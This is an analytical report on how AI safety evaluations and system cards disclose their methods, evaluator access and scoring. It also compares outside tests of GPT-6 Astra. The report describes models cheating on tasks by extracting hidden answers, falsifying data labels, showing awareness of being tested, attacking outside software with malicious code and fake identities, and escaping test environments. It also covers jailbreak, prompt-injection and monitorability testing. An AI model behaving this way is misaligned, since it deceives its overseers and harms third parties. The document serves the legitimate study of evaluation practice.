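These objections all concern giving evaluators access, and they offer little reason not to disclose what access evaluators had. Reuters reports that, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers be transparent about limits on evaluators' access and about redactions.

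## Do reports say how the tests were run?

Most reports explain in general terms how the evaluators tested the model, but few include enough detail for someone else to repeat a test or compare its result with another. *Audit Cards* found that the method was one of the best-reported features, but researchers who looked for specific settings found that most public records omit them.

### The details that affect a score

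The same model can get very different scores on the same benchmark, depending on how the evaluators run it. A report needs to cover at least these details:

| Detail | What a reader needs to know | How it can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The exact wording, and any worked examples in it | Unclear instructions can make a capable model fail |
| Settings | Temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of words), maximum length of output, reasoning effort | A low limit can cut the model off before it reaches an answer |
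| Harness | The tools and memory the model had | A model that loses its notes has to start again |
| Elicitation | How many approaches the evaluators tried, and for how long | Little effort tends to give a low score |
| Attempts | How many tries the model had at each task, and which ones counted | More tries give more chances to succeed |
| Scoring rule | What counted as correct, who or what graded the answers, and how the evaluators treated refusals and cheating | The same answers can produce different scores |
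| Uncertainty | The number of tasks and runs, and the margin of error | A small difference between models may be due to chance |

The number of attempts is easy to overlook. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt, its average score will be about 30%. But if evaluators allow five independent attempts at each problem and count any success, the score will be about 83% (1 − 0.7^5). A programmer who can check five candidate solutions may find the 83% figure more useful, while someone who has to rely on a single answer needs the 30% figure.

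Dhar and colleagues reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and concluded that reports should give the metric and prompting method for every score. They then tried to fill in summary cards for existing models. For OLMo 2, an open model, they found the metric and the number of worked examples in the prompt for all nine capability benchmarks. Their card for Qwen3-4B-Base has no metric for six of the eleven benchmarks and no number of worked examples for any of them.

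### Three time horizons for one model

A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

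The result depended on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model's answers were the same in all three cases. Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried, while counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks it most needed, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

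METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but based this on benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours" would have had no reason to suspect that the test had largely failed to measure the model. Even that figure depends on METR catching the cheating, because an undetected cheat counts as a success. METR also thinks that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so a reader comparing cheating rates would need to see those too.

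### One model, two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the harness can matter. The benchmark is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse its earlier work.

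| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of reasoning effort as well as different harnesses. At maximum effort, changing the harness raised the score by about 36 percentage points. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to none than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

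OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the conversation grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the old messages, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra also found a large effect.

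The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it tests them under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter better shows what Astra can do with the features OpenAI designed for it. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the higher score usually matters more, because a malicious user could turn on the same features.

ARC Prize clearly labelled its results by harness, but news coverage soon dropped the labels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though the scores came from different harnesses. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. That was still a very large improvement, but the coverage exaggerated it.

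Some system cards omit much simpler details. TNW reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, found that Astra's system card didn't give the number of items in an internal hallucination test. Without that number, readers can't tell whether a small difference in hallucination rates is real or due to chance. If one model makes up facts in 4% of its answers and another in 2%, the difference is two answers on a 100-item test but 200 on a 10,000-item test.

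### The Evaluation Cards corpus

Reuel and Hardy also worked on the largest study of how evaluators report their settings, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026). It combined public results from many sources into one database, which as of June 2026 covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. English-language benchmarks and the largest models are overrepresented.

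Most of the database comes from Every Eval Ever, a shared collection of evaluation results in a standard format. Its records come from testing software, public leaderboards and volunteers. The team added benchmark descriptions, which a language model had compiled from papers and online documentation, and model information from public catalogues. Software then matched different names for the same model, benchmark or metric, so that "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4", for example, would count as the same model.

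Reuel and colleagues found 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, and the records for 96.5% of them lacked at least one basic field needed to repeat the test. For most tests, the only such fields are the maximum output length, which was missing from 95.6% of the combinations, and the temperature, which was missing from 93.9%. For tests of AI agents, the team also looked for the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run, but never found the plan or the limits.

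A record can meet this lenient standard without including the prompt, so many of the tests described in the 3.5% of records that passed may still be impossible to repeat.

The team also compared developers' records with third parties' records for 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had reported on. On average, developers' records had 0.0% of the basic fields filled in, compared with 16.6% for third parties.

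The team also checked each benchmark's documentation for 28 fields, including the benchmark's goals, its limitations and how it should be scored. The median benchmark had three of the 28 fields (10.7%) filled in. Two fields, the score and the type of score, were always present.

The 10.7% figure mostly reflects how many benchmarks the description tool had covered, and it is weak evidence about how well the benchmarks' authors had documented them. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a matching description compiled by the language model scored 93%, and the rest scored 11%. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks in the database had such a description, so the median benchmark was almost certainly one without. If just over half had one, the median would probably be close to 93%.

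Of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party, so readers can rarely check a score against anyone else's. "Party" must mean a separate organisation here, rather than a category (developer or third party), because only 180 pairs (0.4%) had both developer and third-party results.

When more than one organisation reports a score for the same model on the same benchmark and metric, the scores often differ. In 94 of 181 such cases (51.9%), they differed by more than 5% of the metric's range. For example, GPT-5's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranges from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations. Some of these differences may be due to chance, which the 5% threshold doesn't take into account.

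### Inconsistent totals and blank fields

Several totals in *Evaluation Cards* don't match. The number of results is 101,843 in the abstract and 101,955 elsewhere, a difference of about 0.1%. The number of interviews is 12 in most places and 10 in others, which doesn't affect the database figures. The number of benchmarks is harder to explain. The paper gives 635, but an appendix describes combining 518 benchmarks with another 37, for a total of 555, and then merging 15 pairs of duplicates, which should leave 540. The database grows over time, so the appendix may mix figures from different dates.

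The paper also gives two rates of disagreement between organisations, 51.9% and 7.2%, and wrongly treats them as equivalent. The 7.2% is a share of all the pairs that more than one party reported on, about 900. Many of those pairs presumably had no metric in common, so nobody could have found a disagreement. The 51.9% figure is the better measure of how often comparable scores differ.

The automatic process probably overstates how much evaluators leave out. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, a guide from the group behind the database, describes a blank as "not reported", but a blank means only that the database has no value for that field. For example, the guide includes a record of the company Writer's test of the model Kimi K2 Thinking, in which the settings field is empty. Writer may have published the settings elsewhere.

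The 0.0% figure for developers is particularly suspect. A record exported from testing software can include the settings automatically, but a score copied from a company's announcement will probably lack them. Some of the gap between developers and third parties could therefore come from how their results reached the database. The best way to find out would be to sample the blank fields and look for the missing values in the original documents.

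Reuel and colleagues describe an accuracy test that covers how the software matched names, but not the settings. The software correctly matched 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. These figures may be too high because the team had refined the matching rules using the same data.

Matching errors can distort the results in either direction. If the software splits one benchmark into two, it can hide that two organisations ran the same test. If errors were independent, the software would correctly match both organisations' names for a benchmark only about 60% of the time (0.774 × 0.774). Correcting for that would raise the share of pairs with several reporters from 1.8% to about 3%, so the main finding would still hold.

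The software can also combine results that aren't comparable. In the paper's example of a disagreement, Hugging Face reports a score of 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, while Arcadia Impact reports 61.8%. That name covers models of several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different ones.

The 96.5% figure therefore probably overstates how often evaluators leave basic settings undisclosed. It is better evidence that public records rarely include the settings alongside the score, so someone comparing two results usually has to search for them elsewhere and may not find them.

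### Model reports compared with STREAM

Reading reports by hand avoids most of these extraction problems but limits how many a team can cover. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a voluntary standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria in six categories: the threat, how the test was constructed and graded, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline for comparison, and interpretation of the results. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

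Like *Audit Cards*, STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test. It also requires the information to be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for details that appear only in a benchmark's original paper. Readers then don't have to find several documents and work out whether the developer followed the original method.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At most 23 of the 28 criteria can apply to any one test, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading. At least one report fully or partly satisfied 16 of the 23, but the reporting on individual tests satisfied far fewer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's report fully or partly met at most five of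 19 applicable criteria for any test, and Claude Opus 4's met at most 11 of 23.

Of the three developers, only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its virology test, but it was also the only one to leave out human experts' scores. Reed and colleagues compared Gemini's results on six tests with experts' scores and found that the model was ahead on three and plausibly level on the others. This comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. Google DeepMind had compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not that it was performing at about the level of an expert.

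That virology test also shows how the format can hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when asked to choose a single correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended asking for every correct answer, which is much harder. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, but its report didn't explain that the easier version might not show an improvement.

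None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria. These included giving an example question, fully describing elicitation, and stating what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic's report, for instance, gave no example from its private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, so readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps. With so few questions, a score near 50% would also have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

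The missing elicitation details are probably the most serious of these omissions, because weak elicitation can make a model look safer than it is. If publishing these details would help attackers or competitors, STREAM still gives credit when the developer shares them with an independent party that then makes a public statement about them.

Reed and two colleagues scored the reports carefully. Two of them scored most of the tests independently, all three discussed disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object. But all three also helped to write STREAM, so they were applying their own standard. They chose these reports partly for their unusual detail, so a typical report from early 2025 would probably have scored lower. They have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time, but the analyses cited by Brundage and colleagues suggest a decline.

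### Red-teaming

STREAM's first version doesn't cover red-teaming, which is harder to describe than a benchmark because the testers improvise. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compares six red-teaming exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and a public event at the DEF CON hacking conference. The cases came from reports and news stories, so the sample isn't representative.

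Some developers invited specialists to attack their models, some paid members of the public, and others used language models to automate the attacks. Specialists usually had more time, and sometimes a version of the model without safeguards. Members of the public often had a time limit, which led some to keep returning to a subject that easily produced harmful answers. Dangers that took longer to uncover may have gone untested. Such an exercise could therefore record many successful attacks even if the testers had covered very little.

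Examples of the harmful behaviour that testers found were public in only three of the six cases. One of those three included a full set of 38,961 attacks. Developers usually disclosed what they paid members of the public, but not what they paid experts. Some of the secrecy was reasonable, particularly for national security tests, where the examples could be dangerous.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) draws on Microsoft's experience red-teaming more than 100 products. It acknowledges many open questions about how to conduct these exercises and widespread doubts about how well they work.

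Almost any red-teaming report could include the number of attempts without helping an attacker. Suppose a harmful request gets past a model's safeguards on 1% of attempts. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Ten attempts would all fail about 90% of the time, while 500 would all fail less than 1% of the time. If a report omits the number, readers can't tell whether a red team that found no way past the safeguards tried 10 times or 500.

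Real attempts are rarely independent, since testers learn from their failures or try small variations on one idea. The same 1% success rate can also describe different weaknesses. If every prompt works 1% of the time, an attacker can resend the same one until it works. If one prompt in 100 always works and the rest never do, the attacker has to keep writing new ones until one works. The two cases would need different defences, so a report should give the number of different prompts and the number of tries at each.

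Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions for red-teamers to answer before, during and after an exercise. The list covers the model version, the team's make-up, and the time, computing power and money used. It has no separate question about the number of attempts.

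## How do recent reports from different organisations compare?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests by at least nine outside organisations. It names five of them and gives the length of the test in days for one. But it appears not to disclose what OpenAI paid the organisations or what their contracts allowed them to publish. This kind of information was also the rarest in the reports that *Audit Cards* scored.

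One card isn't enough to tell whether reporting has improved since that sample, which ended in early 2025. But it is useful for finding uneven disclosure, because one company describes several outside tests in the same document. The comparisons with Anthropic, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) concern individual points, so they can't be used to rank the organisations.

### The outside tests of GPT-6 Astra

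The named evaluators looked at different risks:

- Gray Swan tested prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or email take control of the model.
- AISI tested whether Astra stays within the scope of its task, and how easy its behaviour would be to monitor.
- Apollo Research tested for deception and sabotage.
- SecureBio tested biological capabilities and the safeguards around them.
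- Irregular, a security company, tested hacking.

Four private red-teaming firms, which OpenAI doesn't name, looked for jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get past a model's safeguards.

In the table, "stated" means the card answers the question, and "partly stated" means it gives some of the answer. "Not found" means the card appears to have no answer, although OpenAI or the evaluator may have published one elsewhere. Some choices between "stated" and "partly stated" are matters of judgement.

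| | Gray Swan | AISI | Apollo | SecureBio | Irregular | Four red-teaming firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Not found |
| Expertise or background | Partly stated | Not found | Not found | Partly stated | Partly stated | Partly stated |
| How OpenAI selected them | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Partly stated |
| Payment, contract terms, OpenAI's review of their findings | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
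| Model version | Partly stated | Not found | Partly stated | Partly stated | Not found | Not found |
| Safeguards on or off | Stated | Not found | Not found | Stated | Not found | Stated |
| Information available to them | Not found | Partly stated | Partly stated | Not found | Not found | Partly stated |
| Time | Not found | Partly stated | Stated | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Independent check of their work | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
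| Limitations of the particular test | Not found | Stated | Stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Not found |

Some of the missing facts may well be public. For instance, if SecureBio publishes its own report on Astra, its policy requires it to state whether OpenAI paid for the work.

The only information about how evaluators were selected concerns the firms OpenAI doesn't name. OpenAI has "longstanding relationships" with these firms and has worked with them on several launches, which lets them learn its policies and refine their attacks. Repeat work can also make a firm more dependent on its client, and readers can't look up the firms' records without their names.

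OpenAI describes evaluators' expertise only by saying briefly what their organisation does. For instance, it calls SecureBio a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, but gives no information about the people who did the testing. It gives more detail about the experts whose scores it compares with the model's. For one test of laboratory troubleshooting, they were 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience.

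OpenAI also surveyed 14 external experts when it set provisional danger thresholds for three new biology tests, but the card doesn't state their fields or experience. Their opinions arguably matter more than the comparison group's scores. Astra scored 0.40 on a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, below the threshold of 0.60, and OpenAI acknowledges that this threshold was difficult to choose. If the experts had favoured a threshold of 0.35, the same score would have counted as a warning.

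### Time and access

Apollo had three days to test Astra, and for two of them it had high-throughput access to a version whose chain of thought it could read. Three days is far short of the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice. OpenAI describes the model Apollo tested as "near-final" and "representative", but doesn't explain how it differed from the released model.

The short test affected what Apollo was willing to conclude. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, including in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning effort. Apollo therefore believed that the low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". To its credit, OpenAI printed Apollo's caveat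 next to the favourable numbers.

Apollo also had limited access to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Astra replaced. It couldn't read that model's chain of thought, so it compared Astra's awareness of being tested with GPT-5.5's. At the same reasoning effort, the rates were 41.1% for Astra and 27.7% for GPT-5.5. This comparison doesn't show whether Astra is more aware of tests than GPT-5.6 Sol. Reports rarely cover access to the comparison model, but it can matter as much as access to the new one.

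The card says only that AISI had "a limited amount of testing time", but it is clearer about the consequences. AISI couldn't complete its tests of how easy Astra is to monitor when working as an agent. It measured abilities that could help Astra avoid monitoring, such as solving mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, but didn't test whether Astra actually avoids monitoring. AISI also warned that its estimate for the mathematics problems could be too high if Astra had seen some of them in training. These caveats are useful because each applies to a particular result.

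The four red-teaming firms had what OpenAI calls "controlled grey-box access". They could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, which helps an attacker find the weakest stage but reveals little about the model itself. The term usually implies access to some of the model's internal values, but OpenAI doesn't mention any such access, so a reader who saw only the label could easily overestimate what the firms had.

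None of the four found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to get the model to give help that OpenAI's policies prohibit, and its severity rating then depended on how much it damaged the model's performance. OpenAI's own red-teamers found new jailbreaks that elicited help with developing software exploits. These red-teamers could read Astra's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, which OpenAI acknowledges made the jailbreaks easier to find.

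The different results could come from this difference in access, or from differences in criteria or effort. OpenAI doesn't state whether its own discoveries would have met the standard it applied to the firms. It estimates that one part of its automated red-teaming used computing power equivalent to 200,000 hours on an A100 chip, but there is no comparable figure for the firms, either in hours worked or in attempts made. The firms' failure to find a qualifying jailbreak is therefore hard to interpret.

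SecureBio's entry is the clearest on safeguards. OpenAI switched its classifiers off for the capability tests, and SecureBio used separate configurations to test the safeguards. OpenAI also explains that SecureBio's scores on knowledge questions came from an ordinary pre-release version, while some other results came from a helpful-only version. Without this explanation, a reader might have assumed that refusal training had no effect on the knowledge scores.

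### Similar tests by OpenAI and outsiders

OpenAI and SecureBio both ran a virology test that SecureBio wrote, apparently with the same questions, but their published scores look inconsistent. OpenAI reports 55.78% and a "refusal-adjusted" 63.11%, while SecureBio reports 57.8%.

Much of the difference comes from how the two organisations counted refusals. OpenAI counted them as wrong answers for its lower figure and as right answers for its higher figure, which gives a cautious upper limit on what the model knows. SecureBio left out the questions that the model refused. OpenAI's two figures imply that Astra refused about 7.3% of the questions. Excluding refusals, as SecureBio did, would raise OpenAI's lower figure to 55.78 ÷ 92.67, or about 60.2%, which is only 2.4 percentage points above SecureBio's figure. With 322 questions, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

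So the developer and the outside evaluator broadly agree, which readers can tell because the card gives both scoring rules. The choice of rule can change the conclusion. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 38 correctly and refused 16. Counting refusals as failures gives 63%, well below OpenAI's warning threshold of 80%. Leaving them out gives 86% and counting them as successes gives 90%, both above the threshold.

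OpenAI and AISI took different approaches to a similar question, whether Astra would attack systems outside its task when it faced a very hard hacking problem. OpenAI planted a second, easier target near the real one. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did.

AISI simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra sometimes targeted unrelated open-source software, for example by writing malicious code for a project and inventing identities to persuade its developers to accept the code. This happened in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't specify whether internet use was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

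These results are compatible. OpenAI warns that its test covers only two planted services and can't establish that Astra would respect every boundary. AISI's result has a different weakness, because Astra often considered whether the environment was a simulation and sometimes spotted mistakes in it. If the model attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, 12% overstates the danger. Even so, someone who read only OpenAI's result of zero would have far more confidence in Astra than someone who read both.

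One of the card's main conclusions is that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can't tell whether AISI's test supports this, because OpenAI gives no figure for GPT-5.6 Sol alongside AISI's results.

OpenAI, Astra's developer, reached the more alarming conclusion about the model's hacking ability. It concluded that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra developed a working attack on a protected operating system within 12 hours. After 29 hours, it also broke into a version of a browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

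In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. "Hardened" may have meant something stricter to Irregular than to OpenAI. OpenAI also gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without public internet access. OpenAI doesn't say how long Irregular had, so readers can't tell whether Irregular would have matched OpenAI's result with more time. At least in this case, there is no sign that OpenAI chose the more reassuring of the two results.

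### The short overview and later corrections

Most people won't read a card this long. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, condenses it to seven points and names no outside evaluator. It refers to outside evaluators' work only in the phrase "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing".

As one of the overview's seven points, OpenAI acknowledges that Astra has become harder to monitor than its predecessor. But on alignment, it writes that Astra is stronger at "staying within its authorized scope" and omits both AISI's simulated attacks and Apollo's warning about how little Apollo's own results prove. The full card's opening summary now has a sentence about the limitations that awareness of being tested introduces, but the overview does not. A policymaker who relied on the overview would get the main conclusions without the outsiders' strongest reasons for caution.

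OpenAI has revised the card since publication and keeps a dated log of the changes. On 9 September, it expanded the section on the limits of its alignment tests. On 22 September, it changed Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, because it had set up the earlier evaluation incorrectly. The log doesn't give the old scores, so readers can't tell from it how much they changed.

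Anthropic handled a smaller correction better. The log in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives both the old and new scores for one benchmark, 70.7% and 70.6%, so readers can see that the change was trivial.

OpenAI does explain other changes to its tests. It retired a biology test partly because some versions of the model had worked out the number of correct answers from a label containing "single_true". It also warns that Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public hacking benchmark, may be too high, because the model had probably seen some of the flaws before. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded by recalling a different one. Readers need this kind of detail, which identifies the affected score and explains what went wrong. The card lists no specific limitations for Gray Swan's test.

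### Anthropic, Google and AISI

Anthropic also names some of its evaluators. Section headings in its card for Claude Opus 4.6 identify AISI, Apollo Research and Andon Labs. The introduction to its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 includes a section on external testing.

In its September 2026 card for another model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that "a partner" saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rates the incident as low severity and includes it "for transparency". Publishing it was helpful, but the rating is Anthropic's own, and that passage doesn't identify the partner or give its view of the severity.

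Anthropic and OpenAI both use Gray Swan's prompt-injection tests, but the summary of Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 gives no number to compare with OpenAI's. Anthropic writes there that the model had the best result yet seen on a Gray Swan benchmark. OpenAI gives enough detail to interpret its result. With 15 attempts at each scenario, attackers succeeded against Astra an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used 1,810 attacks and a version of Astra with its safeguards on.

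A claim to have the best result so far goes out of date as soon as another company does better. To find out which model resists attacks better, a reader would need Anthropic's score, the number of attempts behind it, and confirmation that the two companies used the same version of the benchmark.

Anthropic has been clearer about the model version in at least one earlier case. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers, the final safety tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the same version that Anthropic released. That is more reassuring than testing the "near-final" version of Astra that Apollo tested, because nobody has to judge whether the remaining changes mattered. According to the same comparison, neither Anthropic nor outsiders tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for chemical risks.

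Google leaves itself more room to decide when to involve outsiders. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for external parties to inform and guide its approach "where required or appropriate", so unless the law requires their involvement, Google decides whether it is appropriate.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says it contains more essential information than the company's earlier cards, though that doesn't necessarily include more about the evaluation. Google DeepMind's documents had varied widely in the *Audit Cards* sample. One response to Gemini 3 in the newsletter thezvi credited Google with publishing its safety results at launch this time, but complained that the company had not named the outside testers.

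A report's length is a poor guide to what it discloses. thezvi's *GPT 5.5* called an earlier OpenAI card "stingy" beside Anthropic's much longer ones. OpenAI's card for Astra is very long, with detailed accounts of dozens of tests, but it still omits payment and contracts, which OpenAI could have covered in a few lines.

An institute that tests models from several companies can also provide something that a developer's card usually lacks. Most of the comparisons in OpenAI's card are between its own models, which show buyers how much Astra has improved but not whether a competitor's model is more dangerous. AISI, by contrast, has run the same advanced hacking tasks on models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports these average success rates at the hardest level:

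| Model | Developer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 48.6% |

The gap between the top two models is within the margin of error, so the ranking alone would be misleading. Readers would also need to know whether AISI had comparable access to all four models.

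## What must reports disclose under laws and standards?

Laws and official guidance call for much more detail about a test than about the people who ran it. The EU's rules for the most advanced models require more disclosure than California's, but most of it goes to a regulator, and the public may see only a summary.

### The scores of 21 frameworks

As well as twenty reports, Staufer and colleagues scored 21 governance frameworks: six sets of regulations, nine "other norms" such as summit declarations and official guidance, and six company policies. A framework scored 1 on an item if it required or recommended that evaluators report it, and 0 if it didn't. Stressing that an issue matters was not enough. The scores for the six features of the audit card add up as follows:

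| Feature | Regulations (of 6) | Other norms (of 9) | Company policies (of 6) | Total (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review | 4 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| What | 2 | 7 | 6 | 15 |
| How | 1 | 6 | 6 | 13 |
| Who | 1 | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| Integrity | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Access | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Integrity and access scored lowest, as they did in the reports. Only the EU's rules and the International AI Safety Report scored on access, and the latter is a non-binding scientific review. None of the six company policies did, even though companies decide what access evaluators get.

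On the binary scale, a legal duty and a mild recommendation both score 1, as do a single sentence and a detailed list. Staufer and colleagues scored company policies differently, by whether the company disclosed the item. Three of the eight points for integrity came from company policies (Anthropic's, Google DeepMind's and Meta's), so that total combines results from two different tests.

The label "regulations" is also too broad, since several entries were not binding. Brazil's was a bill that had not become law, Singapore's was optional guidance, and the American one was an executive order that had already been repealed. The EU's entry combined the AI Act, which was law, with the third draft of a code of practice.

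The EU's score for integrity is hard to reconcile with the study's appendix. According to the appendix, the draft code required checks for conflicts of interest when outside evaluators were involved, but didn't require developers to mention them in their reports to the regulator. Under the scoring rule, that should earn a 0. Another provision in the Act or the draft may have earned the point, but the appendix doesn't identify one. Without that point, the total for integrity would be seven, and none of the six regulations would have scored on integrity. The EU's point for review has the same problem, because the appendix says the draft didn't spell out channels for outside review.

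Only the EU's rules and the International AI Safety Report scored on all nine items in the checklist. Anka Reuel, who co-wrote *Audit Cards*, was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the EU code's safety chapter, and her co-author Stephen Casper helped write the safety report's interim edition. These ties are a good reason to check the EU's score against the final text, though they don't show that the scores were biased, since knowing a document well also makes it easier to find the relevant clause.

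### The EU's Code of Practice

The final version of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) came out in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined when the Code appeared. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act, although following the Code isn't conclusive proof. The safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which in practice means those of a few leading developers. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the rules underlying the Code applied from 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office can enforce them from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones.

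A company that signs the Code must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and describe its evaluations, including how it ran and scored them and how it tried to bring out the model's best performance. It must also describe the access and other resources that internal and outside evaluators had. The Code therefore covers access better than it covers the other information that *Audit Cards* found missing from published reports.

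The Code also has fairly strong requirements on evaluators' identity. The company must attach any available reports by outside evaluators and explain why it chose those evaluators, based on three criteria: expertise in the risk and experience of testing models, good information security, and an agreement to protect any commercial secrets they see. As evidence of expertise, the Code suggests a relevant doctorate, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years' work in the field.

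None of these criteria covers independence, which appears only in the Code's definition of "independent external". Under that definition, an evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and must reach its conclusions free from the company's control. The definition gives contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies as ways to achieve this. The Code doesn't require the company to state in the Model Report what it paid or what conflicts existed, so the gap that Staufer and colleagues found in the draft remains.

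The definition also leaves room for disagreement. It sets no threshold for financial dependence. A single fee may not qualify, but a fee that provides half an evaluator's income probably does. It is also unclear whether a developer that can veto publication controls the evaluator's conclusions, since the developer could argue that the evaluator can still reach any conclusion it likes.

A broad confidentiality clause in a contract could also let a developer leave an evaluator's report out of the Model Report. The duty to attach outside reports applies only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. To protect evaluators, it also applies only if they keep control over publishing their findings. If a report is left out, the AI Office could still ask for the company's own detailed description of the tests.

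#### Adequate access

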